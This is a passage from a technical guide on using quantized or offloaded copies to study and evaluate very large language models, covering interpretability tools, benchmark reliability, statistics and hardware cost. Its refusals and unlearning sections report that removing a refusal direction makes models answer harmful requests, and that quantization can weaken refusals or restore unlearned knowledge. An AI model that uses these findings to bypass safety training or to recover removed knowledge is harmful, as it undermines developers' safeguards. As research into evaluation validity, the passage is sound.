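2. The original and the rounded model processed the same text, 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.
3. The same SAE, with its own weights unchanged, converted both sets of activations into features.
4. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two models across all tokens.

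Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, damaged if it was below 0.5, and degraded in between. The results cover only the 5,688 features in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma that were active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens. Comparing the original Pythia with itself gave a survival rate of 100 percent, so the procedure doesn't itself create differences.

The table also shows the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for which lower is better.

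| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

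At 6 bits, almost half of Gemma's features fell below the survival threshold, but none fell below 0.5, so moderate rounding degrades features more than it destroys them.

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7 percent of its features had degraded. Duan repeated the test on five samples of text, and perplexity improved by 6.3 to 6.7 percent each time. A researcher who checked only the quantized model's perplexity would have concluded it was undamaged.

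This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original Gemma predicted the text very badly. Its perplexity was 459, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 459 equally likely tokens. The far smaller Pythia scored 68 in a similar test. With more context, Gemma's perplexity fell to 46, which is still high for a model of its size. Something in the set-up evidently hampered the model, and the rounding may have partly offset the problem. Pythia is better evidence for the same point. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3 percent, but 13.7 percent of its features degraded.

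Duan could also predict, from the original model alone, which features would survive 6-bit rounding. A simple classifier using four statistics about each feature, including how often it was active and its peak activation, reached an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. Peak activation was the best single predictor. In Pythia, 13 percent of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 96 percent of the quarter with the highest. In Gemma, the figures were 5 and 92 percent.

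A likely reason is that rounding adds noise to the activations, which obscures weak features but not strong ones. Rarely active features were no more fragile than common ones with similar activation strength. A researcher can therefore use activation strength to identify the features most at risk before quantizing the model.

### How far the SAE result carries

The survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80 percent of features survive at a threshold of 0.8, but only 44 percent at 0.95.

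They depend even more on the layer. The Pythia results in the table come from layer 4. At layer 2, 99.95 percent of features survived 6-bit rounding and 94.7 percent survived 5-bit rounding. Losses this small are weak support for Duan's conclusion that the trend is general. Rounding errors probably accumulate from layer to layer, which would make findings about early layers more reliable than findings about late ones. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so it gives little indication of how errors would accumulate over GLM-5's 78.

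The rounding was also cruder than usual, with a single step size for each row of a matrix instead of block scaling. At 4 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose almost fivefold, so few researchers would choose that version for an experiment. A good 4-bit method would probably preserve more features than the 12 to 15 percent that survived here. No comparable feature counts seem to exist for GPTQ or AWQ.

Correlation also doesn't show whether a feature still affects the model's output in the same way. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) tested this for pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. They switched off single features and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The features that pruning had preserved best had no more effect than those it had preserved worst. A model could therefore keep most of its features and still lose the few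 that matter for a behaviour.

Pruning seems to harm the same features as rounding. When Duan pruned the two models until their perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit versions, the rank correlation between the two kinds of damage was 0.98. Pruning studies can therefore offer some guidance where nobody has tested quantization.

### Tools made and used on the quantized model

Researchers can build an interpretability tool directly on the quantized model instead of transferring one from the original model. Steering vectors built this way are nearly the same as those built on the original.

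Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, made vectors for sentiment and reasoning length. Both teams recalculated each vector on the quantized model and compared it with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

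| Study | Models | Quantization | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and Khalili | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | LLM.int8() | 0.990–0.996 |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | AWQ | 0.994–0.996 |
| Bhandari and Wade | four models with 7–9 billion parameters | 8-bit | 0.989–0.998 |
| Bhandari and Wade | four models with 7–9 billion parameters | NF4 | 0.945–0.990 |

Chhabra and Khalili report a compression rate of 50 percent for every method, which implies that they used AWQ at 8 bits, although 4 bits is more common. The 4-bit evidence therefore comes from NF4. The lowest similarity with NF4, 0.945 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees.

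Bhandari and Wade also tested whether steering harmed a quantized model's abilities more than the original's. They adjusted the steering strength until each version showed a comparable change in sentiment, then measured how much accuracy it lost on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Across three models, the loss at 8 bits was 1.0 percentage point smaller than in the original, with a 90 percent interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. This interval is within the 3-point margin they had set in advance for calling two versions equivalent. With NF4, the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger, which is too wide to show whether the versions were equivalent.

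The steering strength needed for the same effect ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times that of the original model, so researchers should retune it for each quantized version. They also need an unsteered baseline for each version. NF4 quantization alone cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 percent, and a researcher without that baseline could wrongly attribute the loss to the steering vector.

Comparing SAEs trained on different versions of a model is harder. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, and fewer than 4 percent of their features matched. With the seed apparently held fixed, 50 to 80 percent of features matched between SAEs trained on the original model and on a lightly pruned copy. Changing the seed thus altered the features far more than light pruning did. New features in an SAE trained on a quantized model may therefore come from the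 new training run rather than from quantization, and a researcher would need to train SAEs with several seeds on both versions to find out.

### Tools moved from the original to the quantized model

Reusing a tool fitted on the original model avoids the work of fitting a new one, and for steering vectors it seems to work about as well. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic text using an ordinary steering vector and three more complicated maps, which can push different tokens in different directions. Makarov fitted each one on the original model and again on its NF4 copy, then applied both versions to the copy.

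For the ordinary vector and two of the maps, the toxicity of the output did not differ significantly between the two versions. The moved versions could still be worse, since the 95 percent intervals include increases of up to 14 percent of the toxicity that remains after ordinary steering. In four of six comparisons, the third map did worse when refitted, but it changes a lot with any refit, even on the original model.

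Refitting on the NF4 copy changed the ordinary vector by about 11 to 13 percent of its length, compared with 2 to 3 percent for 8-bit weights. Makarov estimates that the NF4 change was at most about 1.5 times what fitting on an entirely new set of texts would cause.

There seems to be no such test for probes, but they have kept working after larger changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes to distinguish unsafe from safe prompts in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to the activations of chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The direction that separated the two kinds of prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original prompt set. NF4 rotated steering vectors by no more than about 19 degrees, so it should usually preserve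 a probe's ranking of texts. The probe's original threshold may still become unsuitable. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if quantization raised them all equally, AUROC would stay the same while the probe flagged more texts.

The Duan results support transferring SAEs to an 8-bit model but give reason for caution at lower precision. Results from pruning studies are more encouraging. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half of the main weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to zero. SAEs trained on the original models performed almost as well on the pruned models as newly trained SAEs did.

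Part of this success may come from the measures used. Borobia and colleagues applied Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B to a copy of the model with half of its weights removed. The SAE failed to reconstruct 2.4 percent of the variation in the copy's activations, compared with 1.1 percent in the original's. Yet the copy's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could hardly predict text. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the features still serve the same function.

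### Conclusions carried back to the original

Researchers who can't run the original model may want to draw conclusions about it from a 4-bit copy, but this use of quantization has the least direct support. The high cosine similarities suggest that a steering vector found in a copy has a close counterpart in the original, at least in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But none of these teams took a vector from a quantized copy and steered the original with it.

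*Cross-Precision Transfer, Non-Local Context, and Capacity-Readout Boundaries of Scale Calibration* (2026) includes a loosely related test, in which scaling factors fitted to a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-1.7B improved text prediction when installed in the original model. The paper's figures imply that, on two collections of text, these factors achieved 79 and 90 percent of the improvement from factors fitted to the original. Adjustments fitted to a heavily quantized copy can therefore work in the original, but the result doesn't show that an explanation of how the copy works would also hold for the original.

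Quantization is a particular risk when studying circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task together, because other components can hide damage to them. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". The correct continuation is "Mary", and certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, raise its score.

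One experiment quantized ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution to the gap between the two names' scores fell by 1.70, but the final gap fell by only 0.54. This was partly because other heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to repeat, lowered it less when they received less signal from the retrieval heads. A researcher who studied only the quantized model would underestimate the retrieval heads' role in the original, even though the quantized model's answers looked almost normal.

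Larger models compensated less. With better rounding of the retrieval heads, 55 percent of the lost contribution reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91 percent in Pythia-12B, with some variation at sizes in between. If the trend continues, an unchanged output would be a more reliable sign of an intact circuit in a very large model. But rounding that looked harmless in a small model could also do more damage in a large one. The experiment left all other components at full precision, whereas a real quantized model has errors in nearly all of them, including those that compensate.

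Some findings about individual neurons also carry over to quantized models better than others. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit, 8-bit and NF4 versions of models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. The share of neurons that are never noticeably active stayed almost constant. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.35 percent at 16 bits and 23.43 percent with NF4. The number of neurons that strongly influenced answers to yes-or-no questions changed more. Across three layers of Mistral-7B, it fell from 1,487 to 1,113 with NF4, including a drop from 513 to 142 in the first layer. In the smaller Phi-2, it rose from 966 to 1,104. These counts don't establish whether the same neurons were influential at each precision.

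### A check on a sample of layers

A researcher can compare a quantized copy with the original without renting enough GPUs to hold the original. They can run prefill on the original one layer at a time, loading each layer from disk. This is too slow for most experiments, but practical for a single pass over a few hundred texts.

1. Choose about five layers spread through the model, including the one the experiment uses.
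2. Run about 50,000 tokens of text from the planned experiment through both versions. In Duan's test of Pythia at 6 bits, 50,000 tokens gave a survival rate of 60.7 percent and 200,000 gave 62.4 percent, so a larger sample adds little. For Llama 3.1 405B, the activations from five layers take about 8 gigabytes per version.
3. Run some of the texts through the quantized copy again with a different batch size, as a control.
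4. Compare the tool's results at each layer, as in the table.
5. Apply the steering vector, or switch off the feature or head, during prefill in both versions. Compare how much the probabilities of the next token change. This tests the tool's effect without slow text generation.

| Tool | What to compare | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | AUROC, and verdicts at the old threshold | many verdicts change, even if AUROC is stable |
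| Steering vector | vectors fitted on each version | they differ more than vectors fitted on two halves of the texts in the original |
| SAE | correlation for each feature in the conclusion | it is below a threshold chosen in advance |
| Circuit | each component's contribution, as well as the output | contributions change while the output stays the same |

For an SAE, results for the features the study relies on matter more than the average over all features. A feature active on 0.1 percent of tokens appears only about 50 times in this sample, so testing rare features requires extra texts that activate them. In an MoE model, the researcher should also compare which experts the router selects.

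If only the later layers fail the check, the researcher may be able to move the experiment to an earlier layer. Another option is to keep some layers at higher precision. These should include layers before the one under study, because quantization errors in earlier layers carry into its activations.

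## Does quantization change evaluation results?

Like DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is slightly too large in FP8 for eight H100s, but a 4-bit copy, at 377 gigabytes, fits. A researcher who tests the copy will usually want to report the score as DeepSeek-R1's.

On short knowledge, mathematics and coding tests, a well-made 8-bit copy usually scores within a point of the original, and a good 4-bit copy of a large model within a point or two. Losses can be much larger on long texts and in safety tests, and many answers can change even when the score stays the same.

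### Knowledge, mathematics and coding

The most thorough test of a very large model is by Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama 3.1. They compared BF16 with FP8, with 8-bit integers (INT8), and with 4-bit integer weights (INT4). The first two formats also round activations to 8 bits, while the third leaves them at 16. The results for Llama 3.1 405B were:

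| Test | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven easier tests | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Average of six harder tests | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 66.5 |

How carefully a model is quantized can matter more than the number of bits. An earlier study found that an INT8 version of the same model scored 10 points below the FP8 version on the harder tests. Kurtić and colleagues cut that gap to 0.7 points with better settings.

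Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits lowers scores more than rounding the weights alone. With only the weights at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B kept 98.7 percent of its average score on the easier tests. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested the same model with NVFP4 for both weights and activations, and the model kept about 94 to 96 percent on a similar set. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 85.1 to between 77 and 80.

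Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested three DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters each. They sampled eight answers per problem on AIME 2024, four per question on five other tests, and one on three large knowledge tests. The weighted averages were:

| Model | FP8 | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
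| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 80.7 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 71.5 |

The 2-bit copy of R1 probably did so well because its quantization method gives more bits to important layers. The FP8 scores came from commercial APIs, so the comparison also reflects any differences in how those companies ran the models.

Perplexity is a poor substitute for running the evaluations themselves. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) found that several 5-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B had essentially the same perplexity but markedly different scores on mathematics and instruction following.

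### Long reasoning and agent tasks

Losses on long reasoning are still small when only the weights are quantized to 4 bits. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found losses of about 1 percent with the best 4-bit method. At 3 bits, losses reached 3 percent or more. Losses were up to four times as large on hard competition problems as on GSM8K.

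QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost more points when quantized than models trained on another model's answers. That may not be a general rule, since DeepSeek-R1 also used reinforcement learning and lost only 0.6 points at 4 bits.

Rounding the weights, activations and KV cache all to 4 bits lowers accuracy much more. *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces most of this loss to tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as digits and operators. The correct token usually remains the most likely, but the alternatives become more likely than before, so sampling picks a wrong digit more often. When the team used the BF16 model for these tokens and the 4-bit model for the rest, much of the lost accuracy returned. Using BF16 for the uncertain tokens instead helped little.

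A tiny increase in the rate of such slips can make many more long answers wrong. If the chance that a token contains a slip that makes the answer wrong rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the share of 10,000-token answers with at least one such slip rises from about 10 to 18 percent.

Quantization-aware training can remove the accuracy loss. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter model with everything at 4 bits scored 65.9 percent on AIME problems, compared with 65.5 percent for a 16-bit version with the same training budget.

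There is less evidence on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) compared FP8 with full precision for several models, including Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Only Maverick did worse in FP8. Qwen3 235B showed no clear difference, while two smaller Qwen3 models and Llama 3.3 70B did better in FP8, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so the hardware or settings probably differed as well. At 4 bits, NVIDIA's NVFP4 version of Kimi K3 scored within a point of the original on two agent benchmarks.

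### Long texts and other languages

Quantization causes some of its largest losses when a model has to find a fact in a long text. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 9,700 examples, using greedy decoding. Across all tasks, the models lost less than 1 point on average with either of the two 8-bit methods. At 4 bits, they lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4.

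The NF4 average includes a 59-point drop in Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on one test, in which models had to find a fact in texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens in 26 languages, or recognise that it wasn't there. Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6 points on the same test under NF4. A researcher therefore can't infer one model's loss from another's, even when the two are similar in size.

In English, the 4-bit methods lost 2.1 to 4.6 points on this test. NF4 lost 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Tamil. The 8-bit methods stayed within 2 points of the original in all three language groups.

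But 8-bit quantization sometimes lowered scores. GPTQ at 8 bits cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on questions about whole books by 11.1 points, and FP8 lowered scores by 1.8 points on average when models had to write stories that met many conditions.

No comparable test seems to exist for the largest models. Kurtić and colleagues left Llama 3.1 405B out of their long-context test because it would have cost too much.

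### Flipped answers

An unchanged average doesn't mean that a copy gives the same answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a flip. When they quantized Llama 2 70B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes, 5.0 percent of its right answers on MMLU changed, and so did 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. Suppose the original answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

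- Of the 600 right answers, 5.0 percent change, so 30 become wrong.
- Of the 400 wrong answers, 13.2 percent change, or about 53. MMLU has four options, so pure chance would make a third of these right, but the real share is typically higher. If it is just under half, 25 become right.

The copy then answers 595 questions correctly. Its accuracy has fallen by only half a point, but 55 answers (5.5 percent) have flipped.

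Quantization changes wrong answers more often than correct ones because the model's two most probable options are closer in probability when it is wrong, so rounding errors can reverse their order more easily. For Llama 2 70B, the average gap was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for correct ones.

Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2 percent, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only GPTQ at 8 bits caused very few flips. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) quantized a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which judges other models' answers, to 4 bits. Quantization changed 2.68 percent of the model's decisions, while its score fell by 0.34 points, a difference that could be chance.

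In principle, quantization could change far more answers without changing accuracy. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models with 60 percent accuracy could both be right on as few as 20 percent of the questions.

Flips matter most when a study depends on particular questions. For example, a researcher might use a quantized copy to find prompts that make a model misbehave, then examine the original model's activations on those prompts. When the model writes out its answers, some will flip even without quantization, because a different batch size can change a long text. Running the original twice shows how many answers flip anyway.

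A researcher with access to token probabilities can also measure the change more directly. One measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities for the next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically close to the average total variation, so an average of 0.05 usually means that the most likely token changes at about 5 percent of positions. Reports give KL divergence more often than total variation. When Felicio compared results from different models and texts, KL divergence ranked the wrong copy as closer to its original in 11 percent of cases, and total variation did so in 1 percent. Neither measure gives the number of final answers that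 change.

### Refusals

The evidence on refusals comes from small models and is contradictory. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. The raters judged 90.6 percent of answers safe at 16 bits, 90.8 percent with a 4-bit method called QUIK, and 78.8 percent with a 2-bit method.

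The team also used another language model as a judge, which agreed with the human raters 92 percent of the time. By its ratings, the share of safe answers was:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a good result with one model is weak evidence that a method will be safe for another.

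Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports much larger losses in models with at most 7 billion parameters. In 7 of 11 copies quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. In copies made for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, it changed by less than 3 points at 4 bits and above, according to the study's main judge.

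The most extreme losses may not come from rounding alone. In two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by more than 60 points while the text-quality score rose by more than 8. Rounding shouldn't improve text that much, so the prompt format or another part of the setup may have changed too.

Kadadekar also found that the refusal direction in every quantized copy had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's. Chhabra and Khalili's similar figures therefore don't guarantee that a copy still refuses.

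Automatic judges can also count incoherent answers as compliance. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports a compliance rate of 78 percent on unsafe requests for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 57 percent for the original. But 42 percent of the copy's answers were repetitive and incoherent, compared with 3 percent of the original's. Kharinaev and colleagues avoided this problem in their human ratings by giving such answers a separate category.

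The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent at 4 bits, but it complied with more requests to deceive (53.7 percent, up from 42.7) and more unsafe requests (19.0 percent, up from 14.7). With 300 questions per test, the first increase is about 2.7 standard errors. The second is only about 1.4, so it could easily be chance.

### Truthfulness, bias and confidence

Quantization hardly changes scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 405B scored 65.3 both in BF16 and with 4-bit weights, and Qwen3-4B went from 51.5 to 51.9.

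Mekala and colleagues tested truthfulness in longer answers by asking models to write biographies. The 4-bit methods lowered the factuality score by 1.3 to 2.1 points, mainly because the models more often gave no checkable facts. A score that counted only false statements would miss this change. Llama 3.1 70B gave no checkable facts in 29 percent of its answers in BF16 and 52 percent with NF4.

Bias can increase even at 8 bits. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using one greedy run and a significance test for each comparison. One benchmark, BBQ, includes questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, so a model should say it can't tell. A higher bias score means the model's answers follow stereotypes more often.

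Llama 3.1 8B's bias score rose significantly from 3.8 to between 5.3 and 5.9 with three 8-bit methods, and to 7.0 with AWQ at 4 bits. The 4-bit AWQ copy did slightly better than the original on MMLU, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-14B's bias score changed less, from 2.2 to between 1.6 and 3.0 at 4 bits. Quantization also tended to make the models' output less toxic.

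A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that earlier work found 4-bit GPTQ lowers a model's confidence in the correct answer, mostly on questions where it was already unsure. Kadadekar found no useful link between changes in calibration and lost refusals. Studies that depend on exact probabilities should measure them on the original model.

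### Unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data, without harming its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantizing the model afterwards can bring the knowledge back. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier work that reported recovery of up to 83 percent.

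*QUAIL* (2026) explains that unlearning often changes weights by less than one rounding step. Suppose it lowers a weight from 0.34 to 0.33. With a 4-bit step of 0.1, both values round to 0.30, so the change disappears. With an 8-bit step of 0.0055, they round to 0.341 and 0.330, so the change remains. With these step sizes, if weights fall at random positions between steps, rounding erases a change of 0.01 about 90 percent of the time at 4 bits and never at 8 bits.

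A 4-bit copy is therefore a poor substitute for the original in a test of unlearning. A developer who expects users to quantize the model should test both versions.

### Detecting a loss of one or two points

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For 80 percent accuracy on 1,000 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the original and the quantized copy answered different sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, and a one-point loss would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

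Giving both versions the same questions makes the difference between their scores more precise, because questions on which they agree add no noise. The standard error of the difference is then about √(f ÷ n), where f is the share of answers that flip and n is the number of questions. If 5.5 percent of answers flip on a 1,000-question test, the standard error is 0.74 percentage points.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss at the usual 5 percent significance level, the loss has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With the same questions for both versions, a loss of d therefore takes about 2.8² × f ÷ d² questions:

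| True loss | Different questions for each version | Same questions, 5.5 percent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 25,000 per version | about 4,300 |
| 2 points | about 6,300 per version | about 1,100 |

Many popular tests, including GPQA Diamond with its 198 questions, are far too small for this.

Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces the effect of random sampling on the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.5 on AIME 2024 in FP8 and 75.4 at 4 bits. Each score is the average of eight runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2 ÷ 8) = 1.5 points, so the apparent loss of 2.1 points could be due to chance. Detecting a true two-point loss would take about 35 runs of each version, and a one-point loss about 140. Even then, the result would apply only to the 30 AIME problems, and generalizing it would require a wider range of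 questions.

### Claims that a copy can support

The table applies to copies made by post-training quantization. Kimi K3 was released with 4-bit weights, so for K3 the limits apply only to further conversions.

| Claim about the original | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on short knowledge, mathematics or coding tests | yes, to within about a point | approximate score only |
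| Average score on long reasoning | yes, with enough repeats | approximate, if activations and cache keep at least 8 bits |
| Score on long texts or in other languages | after a check against the original | no |
| Answer to a particular question | after a check of that question | no |
| Rate of refusals or biased answers | after a check against the original | no |
| Success of unlearning | no | no |

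Small differences between models' scores need more careful interpretation than single scores. If a 4-bit copy of GLM-5 scores one point below DeepSeek-V3 in its released format, the rounding from quantization alone could explain the gap.

If a 4-bit copy of a model reliably solves a difficult hacking task, the original very probably can too, because rounding the weights rarely adds ability. The main exception is knowledge that developers tried to remove through unlearning, which a 4-bit copy may show even though the original does not. If the copy fails the task, the original might still succeed, so claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires testing the released version.

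## Can a giant model be studied on a small machine?

Offloading is another way, besides quantization, to run a model that is too large for the available GPUs. The weights stay in host memory or on disk, and the software fetches them as needed or computes with them in place. A single GPU can run Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 this way, even though the weights take up 810 gigabytes. Whether the speed is acceptable depends mainly on how many new tokens the study has to generate.

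### Copying one layer at a time

The simplest kind of offloading works as follows:

1. The software copies the weights of layer 1 to the GPU, about 6.4 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B.
2. The GPU computes the layer for every token in the batch. Good software copies layer 2 to another part of GPU memory in the meantime.
3. The GPU moves on to layer 2, and the software overwrites the weights of layer 1 with those of layer 3.
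4. After layer 126, the GPU computes the scores for the next token. To generate another token, the software starts again from layer 1.

The GPU needs room for only two layers, some activations and the KV cache, so a 24-gigabyte gaming card is large enough. But every pass moves all the weights to the GPU. Moving 810 gigabytes takes at least 12.7 seconds from host memory at 64 gigabytes per second, and almost two minutes from a fast disk at 7 gigabytes per second. A 1,000-token answer requires about 1,000 passes, which take 3.5 hours from host memory or 32 hours from disk.

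Generating many answers together increases a dense model's throughput, because all of them use the same weights. With the weights read from host memory, 100 answers of 500 tokens take about 1.8 hours, barely longer than one answer would, if the GPU has 26 gigabytes free for their cache. Long reasoning remains impractical because batching doesn't speed up individual answers, so a 50,000-token trace would still take a week.

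### Activations from existing texts

Prefill is much faster per token because a single pass can process thousands of tokens. Collecting activations for 50 texts of 200 tokens each means processing 10,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 billion operations per token, or 8.1 quadrillion for the batch. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak, computes this in 20 seconds. The ranges in the table run from perfect overlap between copying and computing to no overlap.

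| Weights wait in | Copying, per pass | 1,000 new tokens | 10,000 given tokens, with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory, 64 GB/s | 13 seconds | 3.5 hours | 20–33 seconds |
| Disk, 7 GB/s | 116 seconds | 32 hours | 116–136 seconds |

Copying the model's weights from disk takes longer than computing with them until the batch reaches about 57,000 tokens. Below that size, extra tokens add almost no time if the software copies and computes simultaneously.

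For a larger dataset, the software can run all the texts through one layer before it loads the next. With a million tokens, the residual stream between two layers takes 33 gigabytes, which fits in host memory. The software then loads the weights onto the GPU only once, and the job takes a little over half an hour, nearly all of it computing. Kimi K3 would need more storage, because its later layers also use the outputs of earlier ones. A researcher who needs only layer 40 of Llama can stop there and skip two-thirds of the work.

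### Computing experts on the CPU

Decoding a token with an MoE model requires only the active experts. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 has 44 million parameters, or 88 megabytes in BF16. The software can send the token's 14-kilobyte vector to the CPU, compute the expert there and send the result back, instead of copying the expert to the GPU. CPUs are slow at arithmetic, but one token needs little of it, and a CPU reads its own memory much faster than the GPU can over the link. *Efficient CPU-GPU Collaborative Inference for MoE-based LLMs on Memory-Limited Systems* (2025), a study of the small MoE model Mixtral 8x7B, found that two CPU cores were enough to make this faster than copying.

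Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, applied this method to DeepSeek-V3 on a server with two Intel Xeon CPUs, 2 terabytes of memory and one 40-gigabyte A100. The GPU held the 17 billion parameters in the attention blocks, shared experts and other common parts. The CPUs handled the 654 billion parameters in the routed experts. The memory's speed sets an upper bound on decoding:

1. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so it needs 654 billion × 8 ÷ 256 = 20.4 billion expert parameters.
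2. In BF16, these take up 40.9 gigabytes.
3. The two CPUs together read 440 gigabytes per second, so reading the experts takes 93 milliseconds. The limit is 10.8 tokens per second.

Copying the same experts over that server's 32-gigabyte-per-second link would take 1.3 seconds per token. The system generated 5.87 tokens per second, a little over half the bound. One reason it fell short is that the CPUs were idle about a quarter of the time, mostly while the GPU computed attention.

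Batching helps much less here than with a dense model. If the router picks experts at random, generating one token for each of 100 answers uses about 96 percent of the experts. The CPUs must then read 1.25 terabytes per step, which limits total output to about 35 tokens per second, only three times the limit for one answer.

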